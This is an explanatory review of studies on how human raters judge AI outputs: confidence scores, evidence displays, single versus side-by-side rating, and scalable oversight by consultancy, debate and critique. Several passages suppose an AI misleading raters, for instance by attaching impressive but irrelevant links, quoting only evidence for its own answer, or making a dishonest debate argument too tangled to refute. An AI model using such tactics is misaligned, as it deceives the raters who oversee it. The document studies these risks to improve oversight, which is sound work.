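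Raters often need help with answers that are wrong but plausible, and confidence scores seem especially poor at identifying them. Kim and Kang gave their models an answer to each question and asked how likely it was to be correct. The right answer got only 5.6 points more confidence than another model's plausible wrong answer. The two answers got the same score in 46% of pairs, and the wrong answer scored higher in 22%. When a model had answered a question wrongly, it also gave its own wrong answer 4.4 points more confidence than another model's wrong answer. Most of the models were far smaller than the leading ones.

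One study suggests that larger models can have the same problem when they grade someone else's work. In *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 761 psychology assignments and report their confidence in each mark. The researchers found the confidence scores uninformative and left them out of their analysis. No human rater saw these scores, but they would not have been useful to display.

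### What people do with the number

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) reported that confidence scores helped people adjust their trust in an AI's predictions, but that better-adjusted trust alone did not improve their decisions. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of confidence scores with language models in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*. Participants answered yes-or-no questions that required some reasoning and estimated the chance that they were right. Before they could revise their answers and estimates, one group saw an AI's answer, another saw the answer with the AI's stated confidence, and a control group saw nothing new.

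Seeing the AI's answer, with or without its confidence score, raised accuracy by 5.6 to 7 percentage points. Adding the score brought no significant further gain in accuracy, but it made people more overconfident. In the first experiment, people working alone had overestimated their accuracy by about 4 points. Seeing the AI's answer increased this overconfidence by 4.2 points, and seeing the answer with the score increased it by 7.6. These changes came from people who had been unsure at the start. Accuracy and overconfidence did not change among those who were already fairly confident.

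The models' calibration helps explain this result. When the three models in the experiment were fully confident, they were right 14 to 20 percentage points less often than they claimed. For two of them, GPT-4o and o1, accuracy also dropped by about 25 points for every 10-point drop in confidence. Their answers marked 90% were therefore probably right less than two thirds of the time, on questions where guessing would be right half the time. Few readers would expect such low accuracy from a 90% rating. When the AI's stated confidence was between 80% and 90%, its answers made people more confident but not more accurate.

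Sun and colleagues measured how sure people felt about their own answers, which is different from whether a rater accepts a model's answer. But developers sometimes ask raters how confident they are, for example to decide which items need a second opinion. If the screen also shows a model's inflated confidence score, raters may become overconfident too, and fewer of their mistakes would then be reviewed.

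### Confident words in different languages

Most chatbot answers don't include a confidence score, so readers have to judge confidence from the wording. In *Critical or Compliant?*, people reported fewer errors in the same reasoning when it included a few confident words. The effect also depends on the language. For *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) prompted three models to express certainty or doubt in each answer to an exam question, then counted how often the confidently worded answers were wrong.

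In a second experiment, 45 bilingual speakers of each of three languages read hard geography questions, half of them in English. They saw only the opening of the AI's reply, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer. The table combines the results for GPT-4o. Its last column is the product of the other two and estimates how often a reader would rely on a strongly worded answer that is wrong.

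| Language | Strongly worded answers that were wrong | Strongly worded openings relied on | Estimated reliance on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 11.3% | 66.3% | 7.5% |
| French | 16.0% | 54.5% | 8.7% |
| German | 15.4% | 61.9% | 9.5% |
| Japanese | 14.9% | 78.9% | 11.7% |

GPT-4o hedged much more in Japanese, where 59% of its answers contained a weak expression such as "I think". Yet the same people relied more on Japanese replies than on English ones at every level of certainty, perhaps because hedging is ordinary politeness in Japanese and they discounted it. A developer whose raters work in several languages can't assume that "probably" has the same effect on all of them.

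The last column is a rough estimate. The error rates come from exam questions and the reliance rates from geography questions, and multiplying them assumes that people would rely on right and wrong answers equally often. That assumption is reasonable here because participants never saw the answers, but a real rater might notice that an answer looks wrong. Removing words like "definitely" is unlikely to solve the problem. Rathi and colleagues note that people tend to rely on plain statements such as "The answer is..." even more than on emphatic ones. Only expressions of doubt make readers more cautious, and models rarely use them unless prompted.

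### Ten ways to show a fact-checker's work

A separate assistant can provide much more than a score, and a developer can choose how much of its work to show. Si and colleagues explored this question in a small 2024 study with 16 participants per condition. According to Kim and colleagues' summary of the study, explanations made people rely more on the AI even when it was wrong. Jain and colleagues add that retrieved passages avoided this problem. Jain, Bridgers and their colleagues at Google DeepMind then ran a much larger test on the kind of material that raters grade.

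The study used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini had given to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence, and the majority label was treated as correct. The assistant, a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, matched that label on 87.7% of the sentences. Online workers who could search the web but had no help from the assistant matched it on 75.1%. Taking a majority vote among several workers narrowed the gap but did not close it.

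The assistant was much less reliable when its confidence was low. On the 280 sentences where its score was 62% or less, it was right only 60.5% of the time, and people did better. The researchers therefore focused on these sentences. They split workers into ten groups, averaging 72 people each, and gave each group a different display. One group worked without help, and another saw only the assistant's search results. A third group saw the search results plus the quotations the assistant had selected from them. Six groups saw various combinations of the quotations, reasoning, verdicts and confidence score, and the last group saw two complete outputs that argued for opposite verdicts.

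The table shows three of these displays. Evaluators get a sentence right when they agree with a right verdict or disagree with a wrong one, so the last column can show how well they tell right verdicts from wrong ones.

| Display | Accuracy when the assistant was right | Accuracy when it was wrong | Overall accuracy | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% | 33 points |
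| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% | 43 points |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% | about 31 points |

The paper gives the overall accuracy of people without help as 69.3% in a figure caption but repeatedly as 67.3% in the appendix. Only the lower figure fits the breakdown in the first two columns, so the gain from quotations was about 6 points rather than 4. The 45% figure is also an inference, based on the overall accuracy for that display.

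Showing people the assistant's reasoning and verdict made them follow it more often whether it was right or wrong, so the gains and losses in accuracy nearly cancelled out. On sentences the assistant got wrong, their accuracy fell from 61.5% to below 50%. This is over-reliance in the strict sense, because they did worse than they would have done alone. Adding the confidence score did not prevent the harm, even though every score in this set was between 50% and 62%, barely better than guessing. Showing only the verdict and the score also made people significantly worse on these sentences.

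The quotations, by contrast, helped when the assistant was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. A likely reason is that the assistant can reach a wrong verdict by misreading the right passage, and a rater who sees only the passage can still read it correctly. A program also checked that each quotation came word for word from the search results, so the assistant could not invent one. The search results alone did not help, so raters apparently benefited from the assistant's selection of relevant passages, not just from having more to read.

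The evidence that quotations helped is weaker than the evidence that verdicts did harm. Jain and colleagues compared nine displays with the unassisted group, and only quotations improved overall accuracy significantly (p = 0.023). Even if no display had any effect, there would be about a one in five chance of at least one of the nine comparisons looking that strong. Quotations were also not significantly better than most of the other displays. In a follow-up that offered a bonus equal to an hour's pay for reaching 80% accuracy, people scored 72.4% with quotations and 68.9% without help, which was not a significant difference. The harm from reasoning plus verdicts was much clearer (p < 0.001), and the bonus did not remove it.

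The display with two opposing outputs did worst, at 64.9%, though this was not significantly below the unassisted group. It neither helped when the assistant was right nor hurt when it was wrong, so people may have ignored it, perhaps because it contained twice as much text as the next longest display. The assistant had no training in arguing for an assigned side, so the result is weak evidence about debate between models trained for it.

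Checking took longer with every form of help, and search results and quotations were among the slowest. A developer who pays raters by the hour would have to weigh the added cost against the gain in accuracy, and might do better to hire more raters and take a majority vote.

### Using the score to decide who judges

The best display also depends on how reliable the assistant is on the items that raters see. If the rates in the table held everywhere, raters would be more accurate with quotations alone when the assistant was right less than about 74% of the time, and more accurate with reasoning and verdicts added when it was right more often than that. Jain and colleagues found that some of the fuller displays beat quotations on sentences where the assistant was more confident. But on those sentences the assistant was usually more accurate than the people it was helping, so a developer might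 do better to use its verdicts directly.

The researchers tested this division of labour by keeping the assistant's verdict whenever its confidence was above 62% and using a majority vote of human raters for the other 280 sentences, about 15% of the total. The assistant alone was right on 87.7% of all 1,918 sentences. Accuracy rose to 89.3% when the raters worked unassisted and to 91.3% when they saw search results and quotations. Of the 280 sentences, the assistant alone judged about 169 correctly. The majority vote was right on about 200 when raters were unassisted and about 237 when they were assisted.

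Here the confidence score was useful even though nobody saw it. The routing worked because the score was fairly well calibrated and because people and the assistant had difficulty with different sentences. A score that only measured how likely the model was to keep its answer might send the wrong items to people. The researchers also chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences on which they measured the result, which probably makes the result look slightly better than it should.

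The quotations did not produce all of the last two points of improvement. The unassisted votes came from an early round. The assisted votes came from a later one, open to everyone who had taken part before, and many of those raters had practised. In a still later round, with even more practice, people working alone were right on 74.1% of the 280 sentences, nearly as often as the assisted raters in the routing test (75.1%). Routing with these unassisted raters gave 90.3% overall, compared with 90.5% with quotations, so practice could account for much of the improvement that the paper credits to evidence.

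Practice also made some displays harmful. In that last round, quotations no longer helped, and people who saw the complete output, with verdicts and confidence, were right on 70.0% of the difficult sentences, while people working alone were right on 74.1%. As raters got better, they made fewer mistakes for the assistant to correct, and following it was more likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one. A developer who tests a display on new recruits may therefore need to test it again a few months later, once they are skilled.

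### Why studies of explanations disagree

Jain and colleagues showed their raters quotations. Many chatbots instead list links, which readers have to open. Kim and colleagues tested links in the trivia experiment in which explanations made participants more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Each participant saw some answers with three links from an AI search engine, some with an explanation, some with both and some with neither. The linked pages were real, relevant and mostly accurate.

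Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, found by contrast that explanations made no significant difference to how often people used an AI's verdict. They gave 208 people eight claims from fact-checking websites, each with the AI's verdict, its certainty as a percentage and two evidence documents they could open with a click in the same window. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of why the AI was certain or uncertain, and a third saw neither. Participants chose between using the verdict and doing more research.

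| Study and display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues: answer alone | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| Answer and links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 points |
| Answer, explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 points |
| Warren and colleagues: verdict, certainty and evidence | 72.8% | 35.5% | 37.3 points |
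| The same, with the verdict explained | 76.1% | 39.5% | 36.6 points |
| The same, with the certainty explained | 71.4% | 32.1% | 39.3 points |

The two studies disagree less than they appear to. Explaining the answer raised acceptance of wrong answers by 4.6 points in the trivia experiment, and explaining the verdict raised it by 4.0 points in the fact-checking experiment. Each acceptance rate for wrong answers in the fact-checking experiment is based on about 276 judgements, so the true effect there could plausibly be anywhere from a small decrease to an increase of about 12 points. Warren and colleagues conclude that explanations need not lead to over-reliance when people have access to evidence, but their data are also consistent with an increase as large as the one Kim and colleagues found.

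The results differ more for right answers, where an explanation added 11.0 points in the trivia experiment and 3.3 in the fact-checking study. The explanation may have added less in the fact-checking study because people could already see why a verdict was right. About 64% of them opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. In the trivia experiment, people clicked on a link only 22% to 28% of the time, and for most of them the explanation was the only supporting material they read.

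In the fact-checking study, people were also less likely to open all the evidence when they had a written explanation. 83% of those without one opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups with one. An explanation may therefore have saved people effort without changing their decisions much. This is harmless when the explanation is accurate, but it leaves fewer people able to notice when it isn't. In the trivia experiment, adding an explanation to an answer that already had links raised acceptance of wrong answers by 8.7 points and of right answers by 6.5 points.

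The designs also differed in other ways that could have affected the results. Kim and colleagues required a yes or no answer to questions that most people get wrong, so participants who distrusted the AI had little to rely on except a misleading intuition. Warren and colleagues let participants ask for more research instead. Kim and colleagues also showed each person answers both with and without explanations, which made the answers without them look incomplete, and 28 people wrote that they had gone against the AI when it gave no explanation. Participants in the study by Warren and colleagues each saw only one type of explanation, so they couldn't make that comparison. No experiment has changed these features one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown.

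Everyone in the fact-checking study also saw a certainty score, which influenced how often they used the AI's verdict. They used the verdict 62.6% of the time when the AI's certainty was above 50% and 46.5% of the time when it was below. The researchers had chosen claims so that high certainty was no more common for right verdicts than for wrong ones, so the score couldn't help people judge whether a verdict was right. The study used only eight claims, so some of the difference may come from the claims themselves rather than the score.

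In the trivia experiment, people were best at telling right answers from wrong ones when they saw links without an explanation, scoring 16 points better than with the answer alone. Only about a quarter of people clicked a link, so if they accounted for the whole drop in acceptance of wrong answers, clicking must have lowered their acceptance by around 36 points. That is possible, since 45 participants wrote that they had overruled the AI when the linked pages contradicted it. But others said that just seeing links made an answer more credible. Links also raised people's confidence in their own answers when the AI was wrong, from 4.9 to 5.4 on a seven-point scale. A model could therefore make its answers more credible to people who don't click by attaching impressive but irrelevant links.

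Quoted passages can impress readers in a similar way. Warren and colleagues removed the names of the sources, and participants tried to guess how reliable each passage was from its format and language, and most often from whether it contained statistics. Readers could therefore trust a passage too much because it contains numbers. Jain and colleagues' assistant had learned to search for evidence both for and against each claim, but a model that gathered evidence for its own answer could quote only accurate passages and still omit one that proved the answer wrong. None of these experiments tested whether raters would notice such an omission.

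## Labeling studies of single and side-by-side rating

Seeing a second answer to the same question can also help a rater find an error. If one solution to the ball problem ends at 4.1 metres per second and another at 4.4, the rater can look for the line where they first differ. Pointwise rating, which shows one output at a time, doesn't allow this comparison. Side-by-side rating does, but a rater who can't find the error may choose the answer that looks more polished.

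### What each format records

In the simplest pointwise format, the rater gives each output a score, for example from 1 to 7, so two bad answers can both get a 2. But people use scales differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), experts scored the look of images from 1 to 5. The harshest expert's average score was 2.30 and the most generous expert's was 3.65, so a 3 was above average for the first and below average for the second. Researchers often correct for this by subtracting each rater's average and dividing by that rater's standard deviation. The correction works only if the raters saw outputs of similar quality.

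Choosing between two outputs avoids the scale. When the same experts chose the better image in each pair, each expert's ranking correlated with the group's at 0.78 to 0.92, compared with 0.71 to 0.87 when they gave scores. But a choice records only which output is better. A ranking also records only order, but it covers several outputs at once. Ranking n outputs implies n(n − 1)/2 choices, so a ranking of four yields six pairs.

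Raters can also highlight each faulty passage and label the error minor or major, and a formula turns these marks into a score. Marking errors takes longer than picking the better output, but the developer can see why an output lost points.

### From choices to scores

Leaderboards turn votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry formula, the same one that reward models use for single answers. Each model gets a strength β, and

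odds that A beats B = exp(β_A − β_B).

Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, applied it to votes from Compar:IA, a French government website where visitors compare two anonymous chatbots. They shifted the strengths so that they averaged zero, then converted each one to a rating:

rating = 1000 + 400 × β / ln 10.

On this scale, a 400-point lead means that the predicted odds of winning are ten to one.

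If model A beats model B in 75 votes out of 100, its odds of winning are 3 to 1, which corresponds to a lead of about 190 rating points. If B beats model C in two votes out of three, its odds are 2 to 1, which corresponds to a lead of about 120 points. A and C were never compared, but the formula multiplies the odds to get 6 to 1, so it predicts that A would beat C 86% of the time. The ratings are 1167 for A, 977 for B and 856 for C.

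Those ratings would be the same whether all three models were excellent or all three were hopeless, because adding the same amount to every model's strength does not change the predictions. Similarly, adding a constant to a reward model's scores for every answer to one prompt does not change its predicted choices for that prompt, so a reward model fitted only to choices cannot learn that every answer was wrong. Developers therefore also need some absolute scores to tell whether a model's answers are good enough to release.

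### Direct comparisons in machine translation

The most direct human comparisons of these formats come from machine translation. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, had professional translators judge news translations in three ways. The translators marked errors in one translation at a time, marked errors in two translations side by side, or only said which of two translations was better. The same three people judged each translation in every format. The researchers chose pairs of systems with similar quality, which are the hardest to tell apart.

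| | One translation, errors marked | Two translations, errors marked | Two translations, preference only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between raters, Chinese to English | 0.218 | 0.251 | 0.238 |
| Agreement between raters, English to German | 0.235 | 0.359 | 0.240 |
| Consistency in marking shared errors, Chinese to English | 26.8% | 67.5% | – |
| Consistency in marking shared errors, English to German | 45.1% | 78.7% | – |
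| Ties, Chinese to English | 7.4% | 16.6% | 18.6% |
| Ties, English to German | 6.9% | 11.5% | 16.2% |

The agreement figures are Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, so raters did not agree very well in any format. They agreed most when they marked errors in two translations together. Choosing the better translation without marking errors brought almost no improvement for German. Song and colleagues suggest that raters who only pick a winner have to weigh accuracy against style in their heads, whereas marking errors makes their reasons explicit.

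The largest gain was in consistency. If a rater flags a mistake in one system's translation but overlooks the same mistake in another's, the first system loses points unfairly. This happened much less often when raters saw both translations together. However, the researchers collected the single-translation judgements in 2023 and the side-by-side ones in 2024, so the raters may have improved in between. Consistency also rose for pairs of systems that never appeared on screen together, by 20 points for Chinese and 18 for German. Subtracting this rise from the gain for pairs shown together leaves about 21 points for Chinese and 16 for German, which practice can't easily explain.

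The format made little difference to how whole systems ranked. Raters favoured the same system under all three formats in nine of the ten pairs, and the one exception involved two German systems that they often called equal. Asking only for a preference cost about a third less than having raters mark errors in single translations. A developer who only needs to rank systems can therefore ask for preferences alone, but one who trains on individual judgements has more reason to pay for marked errors.

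*Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, July 2026) tested how many translations to put on one screen. Professional translators marked errors in English-to-Japanese translations by nine AI systems and one human, then scored each translation from 0 to 100 using written descriptions of what each range of scores meant.

| Translations on screen | Seconds per item | Disagreement between raters | Disagreement with own earlier score | Errors marked per item |
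|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 | 20.0 points | 9.7 points | 1.9 |
| 2 | 55.4 | 19.0 points | 14.1 points | 1.3 |
| 3 | 53.7 | 17.0 points | 10.5 points | 1.5 |
| 4 | 59.3 | 19.0 points | 8.4 points | 1.6 |

Raters took 31% less time per item with three translations on screen than with one, and their scores for the same translation differed by 3 points less. Nearly all the time saving came from adding the second translation, probably because raters could read the source text once for both translations. Zouhar and colleagues recommend showing three translations.

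Raters may have saved some of the time by checking less thoroughly. They marked about a fifth fewer errors with three translations than with one, and the time per marked error fell by only 13%. The study has no answer key, so the raters may have overlooked real errors or rightly ignored quibbles. Scores also rose for every system, and the gap between the best and worst systems' averages shrank from 22.4 points to 18.7. Raters who place the systems closer together tend to differ less from one another, which may explain part of the better agreement. But rankings from a random part of the data matched the full ranking slightly better with three translations than with one, so the narrower gap did not make the ranking less stable.

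Better instructions can also improve agreement without side-by-side comparison. In a smaller test with different raters, Zouhar and colleagues still showed one translation at a time but added a tutorial, clearer guidelines and descriptions of the scores. Disagreement between raters fell from 15.9 to 13.4 points, nearly as much as when three translations appeared together, although raters took about 11% longer per item.

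### Whether the benefits extend to chat answers

Translation suits comparison unusually well. Every translation follows the same source, so raters can line them up sentence by sentence, see where they differ and check the source to decide which is right. Two chat answers may be organised differently and cover different points, and often there is no source to check. Professional translators can also settle most of the differences they notice. A rater who has forgotten both formulas for the ball problem can see that one solution uses ⅔ and the other ⅖, but still has to find out which is correct.

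In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested comparison on more open-ended work. Fifty-one practising lawyers judged outputs for 30 legal tasks, such as revising a contract clause or preparing questions for a client interview. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the outputs and was instructed to make each one excellent, good or intermediate. On some tasks the lawyers scored outputs against a rubric, a list of criteria with points attached, and on others they chose between two outputs.

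The lawyers chose the output from the higher quality level in 66.9% of comparisons. Their rubric scores put the higher-level output ahead 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% for guessing. The median time was 1.9 minutes for a choice and 4.7 minutes for a rubric score.

These results don't show that seeing two outputs is better than seeing one, because raters also made many small judgements with the rubric but only one overall judgement in the side-by-side choice. About three quarters of the comparisons on individual criteria were ties, so the rubrics may not have covered the qualities that separated the outputs. A single overall score for each output would have been closer in format to the side-by-side choice, but Yang and colleagues did not test one.

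Length also explains much of the lawyers' success. The better outputs were usually longer, so the researchers brought lawyers back for 300 comparisons in which they had rewritten the lower-quality output to reverse which one was longer. They estimate that about 66% of the lawyers' advantage over chance was associated with length, or roughly 11 of the 16.9 points. The success rate would then be about 56% when length doesn't indicate which output is better. This estimate depends on the assumption that an excellent output gains as much from being longer as it loses from being shorter. Length can also reflect quality in legal work, because an answer that covers more exceptions is often both longer and better.

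### When the answers are nearly equal

Critics of side-by-side rating worry that length, confidence and polish decide the result when two answers are close in quality. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a fixed preference for polish does change the result more when the answers are close. Suppose headings and a confident tone multiply an answer's odds of winning by 1.5. Between two equally good answers, the polished one then wins 60% of the time instead of 50%. If the plain answer is good enough to win 90% of the time otherwise, polish in its rival lowers this only to 86%. Close pairs are common because developers often draw both answers in a training pair from the same model. When raters score each answer separately, a small preference for polish might not move either answer a full step on the scale, and both might get a 5.

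Zilinskas and colleagues measured how strongly presentation was associated with winning in about 127,000 votes on Compar:IA. They added differences in formatting, length and language to the Bradley–Terry formula, measuring each in standard deviations, a unit for the typical size of the difference between two answers. An increase of one standard deviation was associated with higher odds of winning by 11.0% for bold text, 16.8% for varied vocabulary and 8.3% for length. Between otherwise equal answers, those odds correspond to win rates of only 52% to 54%. But models format consistently, so small advantages add up over thousands of votes. Adjusting for all the measured features moved 36 of 116 models by ten or more places in the ranking.

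Those features may accompany better answers as well as make answers look better. If votes had rewarded style without substance, adjusting for style should have brought the ranking closer to independent tests of capability. Instead, the correlation with a broad capability index was 0.72 before adjustment, 0.70 after adjusting for formatting and 0.64 after adjusting for everything. The comparison covers only 38 models, and the difference between the first two figures is well within chance. Bold text also had a much weaker association with votes after longer conversations (3.1% higher odds, against 15.8% after a single exchange). People who continue a conversation may judge its content more closely, but they also choose when to continue, so other differences could explain the gap.

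An earlier experiment varied style deliberately. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) used hidden instructions to make models sound either authoritative or unsure, then asked crowdworkers to look for errors. The researchers also carefully checked 300 of the outputs for each type of error. Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more in the assertive outputs. Assertiveness also correlated strongly with overall quality scores (0.68), although better answers may naturally sound more assured. The workers saw outputs in pairs but scored each one separately, so a confident tone influenced them even when they gave absolute scores. They never saw an output alone, so the experiment can't show whether a second output made the effect stronger or weaker.

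In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected scores from 1 to 7 and side-by-side choices for the same answers, then checked whether people chose the higher-scoring answer. The two formats gave different results in 59.4% of 500 comparisons. The study is often read as showing that scores and choices contradict each other.

| | Chose "equal" | Chose answer 1 | Chose answer 2 |
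|---|---|---|---|
| Equal scores | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| Answer 1 scored higher | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Answer 2 scored higher | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

Most of the mismatches involved a tie in one format and a winner in the other. Reversals, in which people scored one answer higher but chose the other, made up only 14.2% of all comparisons, but about a third of those in which both formats produced a winner.

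Ordinary disagreement between people could explain much of this. Bansal and colleagues measured how often one person's choice matched the majority choice of three others, giving half credit when only one side said "equal", and found 62.7% agreement. Scoring the table above the same way gives about 63%, so scores and choices matched each other about as well as one person's choices matched other people's. The researchers also found no clear difference in length between preferred and rejected answers, which counts against the idea that comparison always favours longer answers. However, their model's answers were limited to 128 tokens (roughly 100 words), which left little room for one to be much longer than another.

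The format did affect which model looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on scores from an AI and another on the AI's choices, then used each to pick the best of 64 answers from the same language model. When people compared the picks with a reference model's answers, the choice-trained reward model raised the win rate by 11.2 points and the score-trained one by 5.3. When people scored the answers instead, the gains were 4.3 points for the choice-trained model and 5.0 for the score-trained one. A developer who trains and tests with the same format may therefore overestimate the improvement.

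None of these human studies adds polish to the same answers and then compares single with side-by-side rating. The only direct evidence comes from AI judges, which may not behave like people. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) had a model rewrite losing answers to make them more assertive, wordier or more flattering without changing their content. AI judges then reversed about 35% of their side-by-side verdicts but only 9% of the verdicts implied by separate scores. When answers followed formatting instructions equally well, the judges called a tie in at most 7.3% of comparisons, while their separate scores tied at least 84.6% of the time. An evaluator that rarely calls a tie needs some other reason to prefer one of two equally good answers, and can easily use style. In *The Comparative Trap*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) found that the better format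 depended on the material. With ordinary answers, the AI judge GPT-4o-mini agreed with human verdicts 67.2% of the time when it compared answers and 61.7% when it scored them separately. With pairs in which one answer looked good but ignored the instructions, the figures were 68.0% and 78.1%.

### Order, ties and combined formats

People may be less vulnerable here because they use ties more readily. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), human raters called two conversations "about the same" in 22% of their ratings, while two AI judges did so for 0.6% and 7.4% of pairs. A tie button lets raters avoid inventing a preference, and the translators in Song and colleagues' study used it often.

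Ties also have drawbacks. Among the image experts in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, those who declared more ties agreed less with the group, so some were probably overlooking real differences. Many analyses also discard ties. Zilinskas and colleagues left them out of their rankings, and Bansal and colleagues removed them before training the reward model on choices, because their training method could not learn from ties. Discarding ties keeps arbitrary preferences out of the data, but it also loses the information that two answers were equally bad. A plain tie button doesn't show whether the answers were equally bad or equally good, so a developer could offer "both good" and "both bad" as separate options.

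Order seems to matter less to people than to AI judges. On Compar:IA, the first model won 49.9% of decisive votes. Zouhar and colleagues found little difference between the scores at each position when several translations were on screen. When AI judges in *PRIMEAPE* (2026) saw each pair in both orders, they picked the first answer both times for 15.0% of pairs and the second both times for 4.2%. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), swapping the order reversed 24% to 53% of verdicts when AI judges had to pick a winner. Individual people may still favour one position, even if a large average hides it. The image experts chose the image labelled A between 52.8% and 70.0% of the time, which suggests an order effect unless the A images happened to be better. Randomising the order stops such habits from favouring one model.

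Showing answers side by side can also shift their absolute scores. Zouhar and colleagues found that a translation scored about half a point lower on a 100-point scale when it appeared beside stronger ones. This effect is small compared with the gaps between most systems, and random grouping spreads it evenly across them.

Their format lets a developer combine comparison with absolute scores. The rater sees several outputs together, marks errors in each and then scores each one separately. Two wrong solutions to the ball problem can both receive low scores, and the developer can still tell which one the rater preferred. Hosking and colleagues also showed raters pairs of outputs and collected separate scores, citing earlier research in which this arrangement gave the best agreement between raters. Their results on assertiveness indicate that this arrangement does not remove the influence of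 tone.

Another combination has the evaluator consider each answer alone before comparing them. Jeong and colleagues tried this with AI judges. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on the deceptive pairs rose from 68.0% to 78.1%, the same as with separate scoring, but on ordinary pairs it fell from 67.2% to 64.1%. A human version would hide the second answer until the rater had marked errors in the first and scored it. The rater would then judge the answer of 4.1 metres per second before seeing a neater or longer solution, and could revise the score if the comparison exposed an error. Keeping both scores would show the developer how much the second answer changed the rater's mind, but the extra time would reduce the saving that makes side-by-side rating attractive.

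## Scalable oversight experiments with opposing arguments and critiques

A rater who sees two different answers to the ball problem still has to work out which is right. An AI could help by arguing for one answer, two AIs could argue against each other, or an AI could list the flaws in a finished answer. In each case, the AI may know more than the rater but may also be wrong.

### Four ways to have an AI argue

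In consultancy, one AI, the consultant, argues to the rater for one of two answers. The researchers assign the answer, usually so that it is wrong half the time. A consultant assigned 4.1 would present a derivation, the rater might ask why it uses ⅔, and the consultant would reply. After a few rounds, the rater would pick an answer.

Open consultancy looks the same to the rater as consultancy with an assigned side, but the AI picks its own side, so its case is right as often as the AI is. This is close to ordinary grading, in which a rater reads a model's answer and its reasons for that answer.

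In debate, two AIs argue for opposing answers. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, gave the debaters three rounds, with at most 100 words each per round. Both wrote at the same time, so neither could reply to the other until the next round. One debate concerned American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The first debater argued that a ban had held back an existing market, and cited Concorde. The second argued that the government had only funded research into an idea that proved unworkable, and that it couldn't have banned something that didn't exist. The rater read all three rounds and chose a side.

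In critique, the rater sees a finished answer and a list of flaws that an AI claims to have found in it, such as "this solution uses the formula for a hollow shell". There is no rival answer. The rater decides which of the claimed flaws are real and then grades the answer.

### What each arrangement assumes

Researchers use consultancy mainly as a baseline for other methods to beat. It works only if a rater's questions can expose a false case. Open consultancy can produce high accuracy even if the questions expose nothing, because a rater who agrees with a good model will usually be right. But the rater will catch the model's mistakes only if its arguments for wrong answers are visibly worse.

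Debate depends on a stronger assumption. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, who proposed it in 2018, argued that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, mainly because a debater can point to the exact place where the other side goes wrong. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, use the example of an organiser who checks a conference schedule for conflicts. If one of 20 entries is bad, an organiser who checks 19 at random has a 95% chance of including it. But Zhang and colleagues point out that every extra check also gives a sound schedule another chance to fail. If the organiser gets 2% of checks wrong, a flawless schedule passes all 19 only 68% of the time (0.98¹⁹). In a debate, the opponent would name the bad entry, and the organiser would need to check only that one.

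This advantage disappears if the rater can't check the disputed point. In the ball problem, the debaters would soon agree that the answer depends on whether a solid ball takes ⅖ or ⅔, but a rater without a textbook would have only two unsupported claims to choose between. A dishonest debater could also make an argument so long and tangled that an honest opponent couldn't find the error. Even short steps can be hard to judge. Zhang and colleagues describe experiments from 2020 in which each person judged a single step of an argument. People caught some invalid arguments, but their judgements varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

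Critique assumes that people can check a claimed flaw more easily than they can find one. It also requires the AI to explain the flaws it can detect. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders et al., 2022) points out that a model that "knows" its answer is flawed but cannot explain the flaw would be a poor assistant.

### Early debate experiments

Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer hard reading-comprehension questions. Longer debates did better in a 2023 study by Michael and colleagues, where the debaters could read a story that the judge could not. Human judges were right 84% of the time after debate and 74% after consultancy, in which a single consultant argues for one answer. Many of the errors after consultancy arose because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. Khan and colleagues (2024)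 replaced the human debaters with AI models, and human judges reached 88%. Kenton and colleagues (2024) used only AI judges and found that debate did not consistently beat asking the judge the question directly when no text was hidden. Hiding the story is artificial, however, because raters more often have all the material but lack the knowledge to evaluate it.

### Raters who know that the model is usually right

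In 2022, Bowman and colleagues reported that people who chatted with an imperfect model answered difficult questions more accurately than people or the model did alone. The researchers suggested that tactics such as cross-examining the model had helped. In *Confirmation Bias* (2026), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts and proposed the simpler explanation that people answered for themselves when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't.

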